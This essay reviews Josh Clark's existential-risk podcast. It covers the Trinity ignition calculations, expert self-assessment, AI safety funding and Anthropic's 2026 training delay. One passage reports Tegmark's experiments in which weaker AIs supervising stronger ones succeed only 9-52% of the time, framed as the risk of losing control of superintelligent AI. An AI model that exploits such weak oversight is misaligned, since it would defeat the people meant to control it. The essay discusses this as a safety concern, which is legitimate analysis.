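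Clark told StarTalk that he planned a weekly follow-up to keep people up to date with research, but the feed has had no new episode since the epilogue on 5 December 2018. On Apple's page for the iHeartPodcasts series, a listener "wishing for season 2" wrote that there had been developments in most of the topics since. Clark still co-hosts "Stuff You Should Know" with Chuck Bryant. Apple's *Josh Clark* page lists an October 2025 guest appearance on "Part-Time Genius" about being curious for a living.

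### A movement arrives anyway

Public concern about AI has grown into something like the movement Clark wanted, at least for one of his risks. The turning point seems to have been ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In an open letter four months later, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused.

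*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes what followed as a loss of interest. People began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". That may be true of everyday conversation, but the worry hasn't gone away. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, though that question covers jobs and many other concerns besides extinction.

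Polls showing concern are weak evidence of a movement, though. Someone can tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI and never think about it again, and the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social issues. Organised campaigning is better evidence, and it has grown a good deal since 2018. PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, has local chapters that people can join. More than 100,000 people signed a statement, launched by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Clark advised listeners to question their representatives, and the campaign group ControlAI has gone further by asking representatives to back a specific demand. In December 2025, the Guardian reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians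 had supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

Podcasters have also become more specific. Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, recommends an episode by the NPR journalist Ben Bradford that adapts her own case for AI risk. Although the episode lasts only 39 minutes, compared with more than six hours for Clark's series, it includes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute explaining what he thinks people should do.

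None of this is evidence that Clark's series changed anything. The timing suggests that people became worried when they could use the technology themselves, which fits the history of pollution better than the idea that a few books or podcasts start a movement. That would make it harder to raise concern about the other risks on Clark's list. People can't try out engineered viruses the way they can try ChatGPT, and it would be dangerous if they could.

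Still, Clark's advice about whom to follow turned out better than it looked. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that the six-month pause was not enough, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. A listener who had followed Yudkowsky since 2018 would have waited more than four years for him to propose a very specific policy they could demand.

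## Who should study these risks, judge them and pay for the work?

When a movement demands that a danger be investigated, Clark gives the job to scientists. His main example is the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

Three years earlier Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough for that, the fusion might heat the air next to it and spread around the world. The Germans worried about this too. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hitler's armaments minister recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not rule out an uncontrolled chain reaction, and that Hitler was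 "plainly not delighted".

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The answer depends on whether fusion would heat burning air faster than the air lost energy. If it didn't, the fire would go out. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they throw out fast particles, which heat the nuclei around them. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Air is transparent to most of that radiation, so most of the energy escapes without heating the air nearby.

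Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that the fast particles left all their energy where the fusion happened. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was uncomfortably thin at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose only about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. But the centre of the Sun is only about 15 million degrees. The three physicists thought that heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas Trinity's plutonium core was a ball about nine centimetres across.

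With a bomb that big, Compton scattering would also help put the fire out, because hot electrons lose energy when they collide with light. The effect is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering it and who eventually had to decide what to do about Teller's worry.

The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Clark dates their paper to before the test, but they finished it in August 1946. Physicists had been doing versions of the calculation since 1942, though.

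### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Clark admires Compton for taking the danger seriously, but is much less happy that one man, whom he describes as "a Nobel Prize winning physicist, father of two and tennis enthusiast", set the limit for everyone else.

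About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 6,900 expected deaths. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. If we count only people alive in 1945, the test was worth the risk if it shortened the war by even one average day. If we also count the 10¹⁶ future lives in Clark's estimate, the expected loss is 30 billion lives, and no war aim could justify the test. Whether Compton's limit seems reasonable therefore depends on how much weight we give to future lives.

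Clark's figure is probably worthless. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* and Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* both give one in three million, which is nine times smaller and would mean about 770 expected deaths. Clark admits that the figure is uncertain and that some of the project's physicists denied there was any chance, but he still builds his argument on it.

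The denials came after H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Dudley complained that the bomb's makers had rolled dice for high stakes while the rest of us "did not even know we were sitting in the game". Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He said Buck had misunderstood Compton. Roger Batzel (1975), who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed with Bethe in *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"*, writing that even bombs with unrealistically high yields could not start such a reaction.

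Bethe was right about the physics, but Clark has a better argument than the one about Compton's number. Whether nitrogen can burn this way is a fixed fact, and in 1945 the people who said it couldn't were relying on very new science. Clark points out that Trinity was about four times as powerful as its designers expected. That error was harmless, since by his own account ignition would have taken perhaps a million times the expected energy. A worse error came in 1954, when the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert. The lithium reacted, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of about 6, spreading fallout over inhabited islands.

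Ord and Sandberg had drawn the general lesson in a 2010 paper with the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand. Suppose a safety study puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and one such study in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The main concern is then the chance that the study is wrong, which is a million times larger than the risk it reports.

In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, took up Compton's example and called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligent AI. He and three students at MIT had tried something similar with games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. When the stronger AI was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, supervision worked between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

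All those success rates are alarmingly low, but they vary too much to combine into one trustworthy number. Teller's group could compare energy gained with energy lost, but nobody has an equation like that for AI. Tegmark's demand would still be useful if companies had to publish their reasoning with the number, because critics could check it for mistakes.

### An informed say

Clark concludes from the Trinity test that everyone is "a stakeholder in science", because a single experiment can now affect the whole world. He wants science to put humanity ahead of any scientist's prestige. But he says the public's say must be informed, with "no pitchforks and torches". He also says that abandoning science would doom us, because we need it to understand the dangers.

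Giving the public an informed say was impossible in 1945, because asking them would have meant telling the enemy about the bomb, but it became easier after the war. In the *Bulletin*, Bethe (1946) addressed the fear of a chain reaction in air or water. He called the public's concern "very well taken" and said it needed to be examined in great detail. Clark wants roughly this kind of conversation.

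The argument in 1975 was less encouraging. Dudley was a professor in a related field and still got the physics badly wrong, and a reader with no training had no good way to tell which professor to believe. The experts who corrected him were right, but they had spent years at weapons laboratories, and a suspicious reader had to take their word for it.

In "End", Clark relies on "trustworthy, skilled, trained scientists" to inform the public, but he doesn't describe any institution that would give the public a vote or a veto. One possibility, with far less power than a singleton, is a licensing board for a few kinds of dangerous experiment, with outsiders as members and its own technical staff.

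### Can scientists judge their own work?

Clark asks scientists to start with their own fields. If their work poses an existential risk, he wants them to write papers about the risk and look for ways to make the work safe. "Take custody of the consequences of your work," he tells them. He told TechRadar that many AI researchers thought general intelligence was too far off to be worth planning for.

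He also credits scientists with often raising the alarm themselves. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, planned a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted a year before the researchers announced they would resume.

Farquhar hoped that this kind of responsibility would become normal. In "End" he says that FHI's job was "to poke the rest of the community" and that AI researchers and biologists should then take over the work as their own, the sooner the better. That makes sense, because a virologist hears about a dangerous experiment long before a philosopher does and is more likely to persuade the person planning it.

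The law professor Eric Johnson, another of Clark's interviewees, worries that insiders judge their own projects too leniently. In 2009 he published an article on whether a court could stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Five physicists had reviewed the collider's safety for CERN in 2008, and four of them worked there. One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, also appears in Clark's credits.

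The reviewers' main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, though, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Mangano and Steven Giddings answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the fast ones, and those stars still exist. This is good evidence whoever offers it. But Johnson's worry applies even if everyone is honest, because people who have spent fifteen years preparing for a machine will naturally find arguments for its safety easier to believe.

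Fear of losing funding gives insiders another reason to keep quiet. Clark brings up the Superconducting Super Collider, a Texas accelerator that would have been much larger than CERN's. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug some 23 kilometres of tunnel. A physicist who remembers that has a motive not to tell the people paying for the next machine about a frightening but very unlikely danger. Clark worries more about profit, which can give researchers at a company the same motive.

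Farquhar and Johnson can both be right. People inside a field are usually best at finding its dangers, so others should listen to them, but they have too much at stake to decide alone which dangers are acceptable.

### How neglected was the subject?

Ord says in "End" that when he talked to governments about existential risk, even major ones like Britain's, officials tended to think that saving civilisation was "above their pay grade". They also couldn't fit it into a five-year election cycle, and nobody above them was dealing with it either. Clark complained that friendliness research was lagging, but acknowledged on StarTalk that some serious AI researchers were working on it. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in December 2018, Tegmark said people had concentrated on making technology powerful, "because that makes money, and it's cool", and had neglected to steer it.

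The available figures support these impressions. Farquhar had estimated that the world spent about $6.6 million on AI safety in 2016. Ord later pointed out in *The Precipice* that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Clark wants large sums of money and some of the best minds to go into the work, but he names no funder and no budget. He seems to have public money in mind, because his model is environmental research, which governments pay for. Yet FHI, his most important source, depended heavily on donors, including the foundation Open Philanthropy, which awarded it about £13 million in 2018. The Rockefeller Foundation had also paid for Borlaug's early work on wheat. Clark might have mentioned that donors can act before a government is convinced, given how unconvinced Ord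 found the governments he spoke to.

### Who does the work now?

FHI closed on 16 April 2024 because of decisions by Oxford's philosophy faculty, not because other fields had made it unnecessary. The faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. So even a research centre with willing donors could close if its university withdrew support. Farquhar went to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, which fits his hope that AI researchers would take over the work.

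Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the AI safety field, counted about 1,100 people working in it full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on things like policy.

Governments have also become involved. Britain, the country Ord singled out, opened the first national AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States, Japan and others followed. The British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, more than ten times Farquhar's estimate for the whole world in 2016. But public funding is subject to changing political priorities. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

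AI companies now employ many of the leading safety researchers, though it is hard to say how much they spend on them. If each of McAleese's 1,100 people cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $550 million. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI, so by this rough estimate safety spending would be less than 0.2% of that amount. Clark's complaint that safety wasn't keeping up probably still holds.

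### A developer sets its own limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has begun to slow some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This is an important difference from Trinity, where no amount of care could have changed how nitrogen behaves.

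*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) had described another step that September, which lets outsiders check the company's safety practices.

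Farquhar could reasonably count this as a success, because a leading developer is treating the danger as its own problem without an institute in Oxford pressing it to. Amodei also has a theory of how good practices spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them. That is his own account, but it's plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers.

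Johnson would have more to worry about. Anthropic chose the standard, decided that it hadn't yet met it, and will decide when it has. Outside evaluators can tell the company that it is wrong, but Anthropic still decides whether to train. The company had also been on the stock market for less than two weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares jumped on the news. The jump may mean that investors reward caution, and it isn't evidence of bad faith. But if investors were pleased, the episode can't show what Anthropic would do when safety was very expensive.

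Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay does much less for everyone else. Modelling by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

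Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. He also wants to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and to give the government the power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with that power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits. These measures would largely address Johnson's worry, provided that the companies don't write the rules.

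Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for letting builders decide whether to stop. Its scientists hurried because they feared a German bomb. Germany had mostly given up on one by 1942 and surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, which went ahead anyway.
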